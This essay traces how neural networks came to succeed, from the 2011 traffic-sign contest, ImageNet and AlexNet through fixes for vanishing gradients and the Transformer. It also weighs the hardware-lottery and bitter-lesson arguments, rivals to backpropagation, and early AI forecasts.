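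In 2011 the group entered a contest to recognise German traffic signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who organised it, report the results of the final in *Man vs. Computer* (2012).

| Entrant | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's group, 25 convolutional networks voting | 99.46 |
| Best individual person | 99.22 |
| Average person | 98.84 |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 98.31 |
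| Random forest (500 decision trees voting) | 96.14 |
| Simple linear method on hand-designed features | 95.68 |

*My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber's own account, calls the result superhuman and twice as good as people. That is right for the average person, whose error rate was 1.16% against the networks' 0.54%, but the best person's was 0.78%, and the people who took the test were unfamiliar with it. The lead over other neural networks was also less settled than the final suggests. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* lists the winners at 98.98% in the online round and Sermanet and LeCun at 98.97%.

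Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, credited mostly hardware. Deep networks are hard to train by gradient descent, they wrote, but computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and graphics cards added a further speedup of 50 to 100 times. Multiplying the two figures would exaggerate the total, because the second compares graphics cards with a program that does one thing at a time. They estimated that without a graphics card, training on nearly a million pictures of Chinese characters would have taken more than a year.

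### ImageNet

Traffic signs are designed to be easy to recognise. Learning to recognise objects in ordinary photographs took far more examples. Fei-Fei Li had built a collection of about 9,000 pictures by checking search results herself before she began work on ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She now wanted pictures of nearly every kind of thing people can name, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

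*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team built its collection of labelled images. They took their categories from WordNet, a database of words that linguists had organised by meaning, and entered each category's names into several image search engines. To get more pictures, they translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them all.

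Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates hired for this would need more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to about two years. Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes depended on the category. If two workers agreed that a picture showed a cat, there was a 97% chance that they were right. For a Burmese cat, the chance was only 83%, so the team collected more votes. In a sample of 80 categories, 99.7% of the accepted pictures were correctly labelled.

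Deng and colleagues hoped that ImageNet would help researchers train and test programs for image search and image understanding. In one demonstration, they recognised an object without a neural network, by finding the most similar pictures in the collection. ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 2009, and they planned to reach about 50 million within two years. It eventually grew to 14 million.

ImageNet attracted little attention, so Li turned part of it, 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories, into a yearly contest. Support vector machines won in 2010 and again in 2011, when the improvement was tiny and fewer teams took part. Li began to wonder whether the collection was too much for most algorithms. In those two years, large data and the standard methods of the time produced little progress.

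### AlexNet

The 2012 winner came from Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, where his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained a convolutional network now called AlexNet. It had eight layers, 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, while LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 weights. Programs in the contest could name five categories for each picture, and an answer counted as an error if none of the five was right. AlexNet's error rate was 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

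Training a single network took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, according to the Toronto team's paper. That network had an error rate of about 18%. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet. So about three points of the eleven-point lead came from using more networks and more pictures.

AlexNet does about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions to classify one picture. If training on a picture takes three times as much work as classifying it, 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures take about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This is more than seven million times the estimate for training LeCun's 1989 digit reader. At the speed of that earlier run, training AlexNet would have taken about 57,000 years.

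Understanding AI puts the speed-up from the two cards at hundreds of times. Measurements by Raina and colleagues and by Cireşan and colleagues suggest a smaller gain, roughly 10 to 70 times per card. At 10 to 60 times per card, a single processor of the period would have needed four months to two years to train one network. That was too slow for a student who had to try many designs, but a company with a few dozen computers could have considered it.

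Few of AlexNet's parts were new.

- Convolution and backpropagation were decades old, and the Toronto team enlarged its training set with shifted and mirrored pictures, much as earlier groups had done.
- Max-pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the strongest signal in each small region, was also in the Swiss networks of 2011.
- The rectified linear unit, a neuron that outputs its weighted sum if this is positive and zero otherwise, dates from 1969 by Schmidhuber's chronology.
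- Dropout came from the same laboratory earlier in 2012. Without it the network overfitted badly, and with it training took about twice as many passes.
- The team split the network across two cards because it didn't fit into the three gigabytes of memory on one.
- The team also had neighbouring neurons damp one another's output, which lowered the error by 1.2 points. Later designers dropped this.

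Krizhevsky and his colleagues tested some of these parts separately. A small network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with an older response curve. Removing any one of the middle layers made the results about two points worse. But the team didn't train AlexNet with the methods of 1998, or LeCun's network on ImageNet, so their tests don't show how much of the lead came from size alone.

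### Vanishing gradients

Rectified units ease a problem with how corrections travel through a deep network. By the chain rule, the slope for a weight in an early layer is a product with one factor for each later layer. Each factor is a weight multiplied by the slope of a neuron's response curve. The 2008 report *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* calls the logistic function "by far the most commonly used" curve. This S-shaped curve rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its slope is never more than 0.25.

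If all the weights along the path are 1, each layer multiplies the correction by at most 0.25, which happens when the neuron is at the steepest point of its curve. After ten layers, at most 0.25¹⁰ of the correction is left, or about one millionth. If the weights were 8, each layer could double the correction, and ten layers could make it about a thousand times larger, which makes training unstable. Schmidhuber dates the discovery of this problem to 1991, when his student Sepp Hochreiter analysed it.

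A faster computer doesn't stop weight changes from shrinking in earlier layers. If a training step changes a weight in the last layer by 0.01, the matching change ten layers earlier is about 0.00000001. Graphics cards of the time normally calculated with about seven significant digits, so adding this change to a weight of 0.5 leaves the weight at 0.5, however often the card repeats the step.

Hinton's first fix, in 2006, was to train the layers one at a time on unlabelled data and use backpropagation only for the final adjustment. Raina's networks were trained this way. The Swiss group then showed that the layer-by-layer training was unnecessary with enough labelled pictures, but four other fixes remained in use.

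| Fix | Published | How people found it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled starting weights | 2010, 2015 | calculation | a 30-layer network learned with the 2015 rule and stalled with the 2010 rule |
| Rectified linear units | 1969; revived 2009–2011 | mostly trial | training six times faster in a small network |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | trial, with a doubtful explanation | the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps |
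| Residual connections | 2015 | a puzzling experiment | error of a 34-layer network down from 28.5% to 25.0% |

Suppose a neuron multiplies each of 100 inputs by a random starting weight of typical size s, then adds the results. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum is about √100 × s = 10s times as large as a typical input. If s is 0.1, signals keep their size from layer to layer. If s is 0.05, they halve at every layer, and after ten layers only about a thousandth is left. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio derived a rule for setting the size of starting weights that balanced the signals going forward against the corrections going back. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to rectified units, which set about half of the signals to zero and so need larger weights.

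The Swiss group had no such rule and drew all its starting weights from between −0.05 and 0.05. For some of its networks, this was close to the range that the calculation recommends. For example, a neuron that reads a 3-by-3 patch from each of 100 filters has 900 inputs, and with weights in that range and the group's response curve, a small signal keeps about 99% of its size. Other layers were further from the ideal, but the near match may help to explain why these networks learned without the extra training stage.

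**Rectified linear units.** The slope of a rectified unit is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. Along a path of ten active neurons, the response curves therefore contribute a factor of 1 instead of a millionth. This advantage is simple enough to work out in advance, yet the logistic curve was still the usual choice in 2008. Researchers adopted rectified units after 2009 mainly because they kept performing better in comparisons.

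**Batch normalization.** Even with good starting weights, a network's signals can grow too large or too small as training changes the weights. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google had the network rescale each neuron's signals over every batch by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. The signals 2, 4 and 6 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If the weights shrink and the signals fall to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the next layer still receives −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Ioffe and Szegedy believed the method worked because it kept the signals' distribution steady during training. But three years later, researchers at MIT made the distribution unsteady again by adding noise after the rescaling, and the networks still trained well.

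**Residual connections.** With these fixes in place, Kaiming He's group found that a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the training pictures. Overfitting couldn't explain this, because it would have lowered the error on those pictures. The corrections didn't seem to be vanishing either, because the networks used batch normalization and the group checked the size of the slopes. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input along unchanged, but gradient descent didn't find that solution. The group made it the default by adding each block's input to its output, so that a block that has learned nothing still passes its input along.

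The addition also changes the product of slopes. If a block's own slope is 0.25, its total slope is 1.25, and ten of them multiply to about 9 instead of about a millionth. That is somewhat large, which is one reason designers combine residual connections with normalization. Kaiming He's group won the 2015 ImageNet contest with networks of up to 152 layers and an error rate of 3.6%.

The calculations for setting starting weights came before the successes they made possible, but normalization still lacked a convincing explanation years later. Fast hardware also helped with the trial and error. Researchers could notice that a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one only because they had enough computing power to train both.

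### Why the Transformer used graphics chips better than the LSTM

The LSTM had its own remedy for vanishing gradients, a protected memory that can carry a signal from one word to the next while multiplying it by a factor close to 1. But the LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 rounds of calculation. Developers can use more of the graphics card's capacity in each round by training on many texts at once, but the rounds still have to run in order, and the card's memory limits how many texts fit.

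The Transformer removes this dependence between words during training. The computer already has the whole text, so it can stack the numbers for all 1,000 words into one table and multiply it by the weights in a single operation. A mask hides the later words so the network can't copy the word it has to predict. Attention also connects any two words directly, whereas in an LSTM a correction from the last word to the first must pass through 999 steps.

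Attention requires extra arithmetic, about a million comparisons between words for a text of 1,000 words. A graphics card can do them all at once, which can take less time than 1,000 small steps in a row. This advantage applies to training and to reading a prompt, but a Transformer still writes one word at a time because each new word depends on the one before.

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017 and named parallel training as one of their main aims. Their smaller model trained in 12 hours on eight Nvidia cards. It scored 27.3 on a standard English-to-German translation test, compared with 24.6 for Google's earlier LSTM system, and by their estimate its training took about a seventh as many arithmetic operations. That estimate doesn't account for the Transformer's better use of the chips, so the saving in time could be even larger.

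Nvidia designed its 2006 graphics cards for games, and researchers had to fit their neural networks to them. By 2017 the match between networks and chips was no longer an accident, because chip designers and network designers were each taking account of what the other had built. A month before the Transformer appeared that year, Nvidia announced a chip with special circuits for the matrix multiplications in neural networks.

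### Which steps the revival could have done without

A case history is good evidence about the order of events. Schmidhuber's group beat other methods with GPU-trained networks a year before AlexNet, so AlexNet wasn't the first proof that this was possible. The group used neither rectified units nor layer-by-layer training, so neither was necessary for its contests. The two ImageNet contests before AlexNet produced no breakthrough, so the dataset alone wasn't enough.

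Documents from the time are better evidence of what people expected than later memories are. Nvidia's announcement and the ImageNet paper record hopes from before the outcome was known, whereas Ng, Li and Hinton told their stories after they had been proved right. People who ignored similar advice and failed have had less reason to write about it. A reader of Understanding AI's account adds that the sceptics had a point, because none of the components worked well until someone combined them.

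It is much harder to tell whether a particular step, such as using Mechanical Turk, was indispensable. Li estimated that undergraduates would need 18 years to check the whole collection, but the contest used only about a tenth of the pictures. If the work shrank in proportion, they could have checked that part in about two years. Without Mechanical Turk, the team might have built a smaller ImageNet or might never have started on one, and we can't tell from the record which would have happened.

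Graphics cards also had a substitute. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, from 2013, describes increasing computing power either by connecting many ordinary machines or by using GPUs. Google connected 1,000 machines for *Building high level features*, a 2012 project that trained a network on frames from YouTube videos. Without gaming cards, a large company might still have trained something like AlexNet, though it is unclear from these events how many years later it would have tried. Two students in Toronto could hardly have done it.

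## Whether the success of neural networks was luck

People who call the success of neural networks lucky may mean any of three things. One is that the timing was lucky, because suitable chips came from the games market. Another is that neural networks were lucky to win, because a different method might have beaten them if other chips had been common. The third is that researchers were lucky to find the training fixes, such as rectified units, which they found largely by trial. Each claim needs its own evidence, since someone can accept that the timing was luck and still think that neural networks would have won on any chip.

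### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that an algorithm can fail solely because the machines are too slow, the parts are too crude or the programming languages are awkward, so a failure is weak evidence against the algorithm itself.

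Her early example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837. He never built it, partly because he struggled to make its parts precisely enough. About a century later, engineers rediscovered several of his ideas, including memory and conditional branching (choosing the next step based on an earlier result). By then they had vacuum tubes, which other people had developed for radio and radar.

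Hooker next argues that AI researchers could do little about their hardware. Developing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. As long as ordinary processors kept getting faster, a specialised chip could be out of date before it had paid for itself. Researchers therefore used machines designed for other people's needs, and whether an idea suited those machines depended largely on chance.

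Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had combined backpropagation with convolutional networks by 1989, but deep networks took about three more decades to gain wide acceptance. She blames this mostly on ordinary processors, which are bad at multiplying large tables of numbers. Software was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write.

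Hooker somewhat overstates this history. She writes that ordinary processors made it impossible to train networks with several layers, but LeCun's team trained its digit reader on a workstation in 1989. The larger problem is that neural networks lost the lottery for decades and then won. This is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can delay a good method, but it isn't an example of the right hardware letting a worse method win permanently. Her nearest example is rule-based AI, which eventually lost, though she thinks it owed some of its long popularity to LISP and Prolog.

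Her last premise is that chip designers now build for methods that have already succeeded, because a chip makes money only if it stays in use for years. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), for example, are designed for the matrix multiplications in neural networks. A new method therefore has to compete with older ones that have had years of engineering behind them. Hooker cites capsule networks, which were meant to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts better than convolutional networks do. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance collapsed on graphics chips and TPUs.

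### How much time the games market saved

The case for lucky timing is strong. Hooker notes that engineers were already trying to build special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. These projects stayed small and scattered because they shared no software and had no mass market to pay for development. Gamers later provided a mass market for chips that AI researchers could use but had been unable to fund.

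Without graphics cards, researchers might have waited roughly five to ten years longer. Cireşan and colleagues measured speed-ups of 10 to 60 times from a graphics card. If ordinary computers doubled in speed every 20 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law, they would have become ten times faster in five and a half years and 60 times faster in almost ten. On that assumption, someone could have trained AlexNet on one ordinary computer in about a week sometime between 2018 and 2022.

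The true delay might have been longer, because Moore's law slowed in the 2010s, or shorter, because a company could have connected many processors. Seismologists and engineers also wanted parallel arithmetic, but their demand alone probably would not have supported a cheap mass-market card, given that CUDA downloads fell for three years after 2009.

It's also unclear how much earlier chips would have helped. Even if a student could have bought a graphics card like Nvidia's in 1995, the World Wide Web was still small and there was no ImageNet to train on. The games market probably brought the success of neural networks forward by several years. That is a long time in a research career but short compared with the half century between the perceptron and that success.

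### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, sees the same outcome as predictable. He argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve a program by adding human knowledge, which helps in the short run. But computing keeps getting cheaper, the hand-built program stops improving, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes it.

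Sutton gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with self-play as well as search. In speech recognition, programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost a 1970s competition to statistical methods that did much more computation. In vision, researchers wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and later replaced them with networks that learn their own features.

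The researcher Beren Millidge gives an economic version of the argument. Either people or machines can find patterns, and the sensible mix depends on their prices. Suppose an expert can make an improvement for $500, while a computer needs $5,000 of calculation to find it. A laboratory should hire the expert. But if the price of computing halves every two years, the same calculation costs about $39 after 14 years, and the expert can't compete. Hand-built systems were therefore a reasonable choice in 1980, and they later lost because computing became cheaper, not because of luck.

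Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than his summary. Deep Blue searched on an enormous scale, but it also relied on a scoring formula full of human chess knowledge. Sutton also lists only general methods that succeeded and leaves out those that failed to improve with more computation, so a researcher can't use his four cases to predict which methods will improve.

Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within a week with six objections:

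- People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this as well would raise the computing cost by many orders of magnitude.
- Networks also lack built-in abilities that people have, such as seeing a colour as the same in different light. One network took a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Collecting and labelling pictures to correct this takes human work too.
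- People still have to choose a suitable network design and training procedure for most problems.
- People can learn from a handful of examples where a network needs a huge collection, and only large companies can afford the computation.
- Moore's law is slowing, and power is a constraint. A self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts, and a human brain about 20.
- Special chips save power but tie the hardware to particular solutions.

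His general complaint is that Sutton counts the human effort saved in one place but overlooks the effort added in another. Bachmann and colleagues' experiments with photographs partly support his first point, since their plain networks performed much worse than a convolutional one on ImageNet even with millions of extra pictures. But the extra pictures closed the gap on easier tests, as Sutton would expect. Training compute has also kept growing so far, even though Moore's law has slowed.

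Sutton and Brooks are partly answering different questions. Sutton compares methods by how well they eventually perform as computation grows, while Brooks compares them by the total resources they require. A convolutional network can be an example for both, since its designers built in one fact about pictures and let it learn the rest.

Language models are a harder case for Sutton's lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they clearly use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he would count as another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. He pointed out that models given the goal of solving mathematical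 problems had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. He added that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that this is because people get locked into it.

Many people cite "The Bitter Lesson" as the reason to build larger language models, while its author expects methods that make better use of computation to overtake those models. Both readings fit the essay, so it is hard to use as evidence that neural networks, or any other particular method, were bound to win. It supports the weaker conclusion that methods able to turn cheap computation into better results had a large advantage over hand-built ones.

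Brooks also expects today's methods to lose their lead eventually. In his November 2026 essay, he compares them to steam power, which transformed many industries over about 200 years but then lost the competition to power cars and never suited aircraft. Neural networks and reinforcement learning may likewise "run out of steam", he writes, though nobody knows when. Since new technologies take decades to become practical, he wants researchers to work on successors now. Brooks uses the analogy to warn about the future. It isn't evidence that past success was luck, because steam was still a good choice for a locomotive in 1850.

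### Independent discovery as a test

Separate groups succeeded with neural networks at about the same time, which would be unlikely if success had depended on a rare accident. Schmidhuber's group won contests in 2011 and Hinton's in 2012. Sermanet and LeCun's network almost matched that of Schmidhuber's group in the online round of the traffic-sign contest. Several people also developed versions of backpropagation independently, although historians disagree about the dates. If Krizhevsky had chosen another subject for his doctorate, someone else would probably have made the breakthrough within a few years.

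But independent groups can share the same luck. The groups in Switzerland, Toronto and Stanford all trained on Nvidia gaming cards. We would expect them to agree if neural networks were the best method overall, but also if they were the best method only for those cards. Their agreement is evidence against luck in who did the work, but it doesn't show whether neural networks succeeded because they suited the available hardware.

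The general advantage of learning and search probably did not come from one kind of chip, because the winning methods Sutton describes ran on the ordinary computers of the 1970s, on Deep Blue's custom chips and on graphics cards. Neural networks also read cheques on ordinary processors in the 1990s, and Google trained a large one on 1,000 ordinary machines in 2012.

But hardware probably did affect which method was ahead in a given year, since support vector machines led the ImageNet contest until a team entered a neural network trained on graphics cards. We don't know how support vector machines would have done with as much computation and engineering effort. Their tiny improvement in 2011 suggests they were running out of easy gains, but one year's contest is weak evidence.

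### One principle adapted to different machines

Millidge argues against the hardware lottery by comparing neural networks with brains. He thinks both depend on the same principle, a large and flexible network that learns to predict from huge amounts of data, and that they look different because they run on different hardware. A brain has to run on 10 to 20 watts, so its neurons fire slowly and most of the possible connections between them are missing. It also has to learn from one experience at a time. A graphics chip has plenty of power but is efficient only at large, regular calculations and is slow to fetch data from memory. Developers therefore train on many examples at once and use dense tables of weights, even when many of the weights are unnecessary.

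If he is right, other chips would still have led to neural networks, but of another kind, perhaps with fewer connections and more feedback between layers. Luck would then have determined the form of today's neural networks but not their basic principle.

Millidge says he is stating this more strongly than he believes it. His evidence is two examples, the brain and the graphics chip, which aren't fully independent because McCulloch and Pitts began with a simplified nerve cell. He also points to similarities that nobody copied, such as the internal patterns that networks and brains develop when they process the same kind of information, though he says the reasons for these are mostly unclear. Nobody knows how the brain corrects its connections, so the shared principle has to be loose.

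### The old algorithms that people have forgotten

The claim that old ideas worked once computers became powerful enough is subject to selection bias. Suppose researchers published 100 learning methods before 1990 and five are in use today. A history of those five would suggest that old methods needed only more computing power, even though the other 95 are not in use. Nobody has counted the actual methods, so the true proportion is unknown.

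Most early neural-network research has been forgotten. According to Millidge, the three main ideas that survived are networks with many layers, backpropagation, and training on large amounts of natural data with little interference. Most of the network designs and learning rules of the 1980s did not survive. He adds that spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses as nerve cells do, have never worked at scale.

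This makes the winners look more foresighted than they were. In 1990, someone who believed in neural networks had no reliable way to tell which version would succeed, and many equally confident people were working on versions that failed. It also leaves open why each method failed. A forgotten method may have been bad, or it may never have had suitable hardware and a few years of careful tuning. In 1995, backpropagation in deep networks would have been hard to tell apart from a method that didn't work.

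### What it costs to leave the usual tools

Hooker has claimed that unusual ideas have become more expensive to try. She and others tested this by studying whether AI software still works when moved to another kind of chip. For that study, *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), they took more than 60 functions from each of three popular programming libraries, including the 20 most-used functions and random samples from the rest. They ran each function on an Nvidia graphics chip and on a Google TPU.

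| Library | Functions that partly or completely failed on the graphics chip | Functions that partly or completely failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. Among PyTorch's 20 most-used functions, 46% failed on the TPU. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. A sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long, while a standard convolution took about one and a half times as long.

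A real project would slow down less than these measurements suggest. Mince and colleagues timed small tasks that finish quickly, so moving the data or preparing the program for the chip can take most of the time. A training run that lasts for weeks does many of these steps only once. The failures are more informative, because a function that doesn't run at all stops the project until someone rewrites it.

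JAX shows that the problem isn't built into the chips. Google's programmers designed it with TPUs in mind, and almost all of it worked on both chips. Moving an idea is therefore easy if someone has already paid for the software, and companies pay for software that many customers use. The study doesn't show that any better method has lost for this reason. Both chips are good at matrix multiplication, so a method that needs something quite different would probably be harder to move than these tests suggest.

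In a post for the computer-architecture group SIGARCH, two Google DeepMind engineers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, describe how this can become self-reinforcing. Chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms dominate, and companies then build more specialised chips for them. Nobody uses other kinds of hardware because they lack software support, so nobody adds that support. They also give the opposite case, that neural networks won fairly because they improved with more computation, and that concentrating on one kind of chip speeds up everyone's work. They suggest making the winning chips more flexible, as Nvidia did when it opened its graphics chips to other uses. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) makes a more radical proposal, that designers plan the algorithm and the physics of the chip together. It argues that people already fit algorithms to hardware,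 whether they mean to or not.

The cost of running today's models also weakens the lock-in. In predictions quoted by New Savanna (2026), Brooks argues that this cost creates an enormous incentive to replace the models' neurons, organisation and learning methods. The largest models need more than a terabyte of memory, far too much for a phone. If a rival method were clearly much cheaper, companies that spend billions on computing would have a strong reason to pay for new chips. The lock-in is a greater obstacle to a method that would be better only after ten years of development, since nobody can demonstrate the saving in advance.

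*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the lottery made some designs cheap, fast and convenient enough to dominate research. It also argues that this does not make the Transformer's success empty or prove that its rivals were better.

### Rivals to backpropagation since 2025

The best way to find out whether another method could have won is to test one properly. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* for evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores them, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well, without calculating slopes.

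In a simple example, a single weight w should be 3, and the score is −(w − 3)². Starting from w = 0, the program tries 0.1 and −0.1, which score −8.41 and −9.61. The scores differ by 1.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is 6. Calculus gives the same answer, but the program needed only the two scores. The method also works for networks whose output jumps, such as those built from threshold neurons, where backpropagation has no slope to use.

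An evolution strategy needs a very large number of copies of a model with billions of weights. These copies run inefficiently on graphics chips because each has its own weights, so the chip spends its time fetching numbers that it uses only briefly. Sarkar and colleagues instead altered each table of weights by adding the product of two much smaller tables of random numbers. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the simplest version needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million, and all the copies can share the original weights. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights and large numbers of copies.

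That hundredfold gain is some of the clearest evidence for the hardware lottery. An old method had looked hopeless at this size partly because its arithmetic was poorly suited to the chips, and changing the arithmetic removed much of the handicap.

It is much weaker evidence that the method could have beaten backpropagation. The team trained a small recurrent language model that used only whole-number arithmetic, and it scored 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by backpropagation (lower is better). But the Transformer used plain gradient descent instead of a stronger variant such as AdamW, and the two models do not appear to have had equal compute. The largest run used 1,048,576 altered copies of the model at every step, with a batch of 16 texts. If each copy read only one text, each step required over a million runs of the model, while backpropagation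 on 16 texts takes about as much computation as 48 runs.

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, if the alterations are small enough, their method's corrections approach those of gradient descent as the number of weights grows. In large networks, the rival method is therefore another way to estimate the same slopes, which fits Millidge's idea of one principle with several forms. The method may also have practical drawbacks. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models trained this way lose abilities they had before.

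Other alternatives to backpropagation avoid sending errors back through the whole network. In the forward-forward method, which Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer learns from its own score. *The Price of Locality* (2026) investigates why the method does worse than backpropagation, and *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) finds that tests on artificial data overstate how well it scales on real data.

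In predictive coding, the network first adjusts the activity of its neurons to reduce the mismatch between neighbouring layers, then changes each weight according to the mismatch that remains beside it. The 2025 thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* extended this to networks of more than 100 layers, with competitive results on simple tasks. It suggests that the method may match backpropagation's efficiency in computation and memory only on non-digital hardware, such as analog chips. The hardware lottery concerns methods like this, which might succeed on machines that hardly anyone has. That possibility will remain untested until someone builds such a machine at scale.

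The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) finds that researchers have tried many network designs, but the largest successful systems all rely on backpropagation or something close to it. Al Mubasher and Awad think hardware reinforces this reliance, because common chips handle scattered local updates poorly.

Close relatives of the Transformer do get fair trials. *SMELT* (2026) compared a Transformer variant that reuses its layers with a standard version in 96 matched pairs, at sizes up to 54 billion weights. The variant reached a lower loss at every size for similar compute. *ArchSpace* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing new designs at the same five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. It tests each design first with the old design's settings and then with a model size chosen to suit the new one, so that the new design doesn't lose merely because the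 old one has had more tuning.

No such trial exists for predictive coding or the forward-forward method. Their poor results in small experiments count against them, but not decisively, since Gundlach and colleagues found that a design's advantage can grow with compute. The xLSTM did get a large trial against Transformers and was competitive. Because it is also a neural network trained by backpropagation, the result suggests that the Transformer's particular design was replaceable but leaves open whether the success of neural networks was luck.

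### Fixes found by trial

Chance clearly affected which training fixes people found and when. Rectified units were described in print 40 years before they became popular, and the inventors of batch normalization were probably wrong about why it worked. But the success of neural networks depended less on any single discovery than these examples suggest, because several fixes deal with the same problem.

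Suppose there are five remedies for vanishing gradients, any one is enough, and each has a 30% chance of being found in a given decade. The chance of finding none is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 83%. The real fixes weren't fully independent, and the deepest networks needed more than one. Still, the Swiss group won its contests without rectified units or layer-by-layer training, and LSTMs handled the problem differently.

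Hochreiter had identified the problem in 1991, so researchers also knew that a fix had to keep the corrections from shrinking or growing too much on their way back. Faster machines then let them try more candidates, which made them less dependent on a lucky guess. Thirty training runs of the original digit reader would have taken about three months on LeCun's 1989 workstation, but they take about 45 minutes on Karpathy's laptop.

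For the same reason, we should be careful when judging backpropagation's rivals. Tens of thousands of people have spent years removing obstacles from networks trained by backpropagation, while far fewer have worked on predictive coding. Its remaining problems may be permanent, or a change as simple as the rectified unit may solve them.

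## What forecasters predicted and what happened

If cheaper computation was bound to make neural networks succeed, someone should have been able to predict it. People have published predictions about AI since 1950. How good those predictions look depends on whether they were about the price of computation, the error a model would reach, what the model would be able to do, which method would work, or when an advance would happen.

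Forecasters were most accurate about the price of computation. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, from about 60 to about 65,000. He could predict this without knowing what programs the chips would run. The number grew at roughly that pace. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept close to it for decades, partly because chip makers planned their work around the forecast.

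### Turing, Simon and Newell, and Dreyfus

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage (125 megabytes) would play it so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Home computers in 2000 commonly had 64 or 128 megabytes of memory, so he was almost exactly right about the hardware.

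Turing's date for a program that could pass as human in conversation was about 25 years too early. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat with a person and a program for five minutes. When the programs had instructions to play a particular character, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 trillion bits, or 6,500 times the memory Turing expected. Either conversation takes far more memory than he thought, or nobody has found the compact program he had in mind.

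Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at this rate sixty people would need fifty years to fill the machine's memory. He therefore suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it with rewards, punishments and typed orders. Developers now use rewards, but only after a model has learned from far more text than any teacher could type.

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. They had some reason for confidence, since their own program had already proved 38 theorems from a standard work on logic. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 39 years after the prediction. The Robbins conjecture, which William McCune's program EQP proved in 1996, is a fair candidate for the important theorem, though what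 counts as important is arguable. Simon and Newell also favoured chess programs that look at a few promising moves, whereas Deep Blue searched every line.

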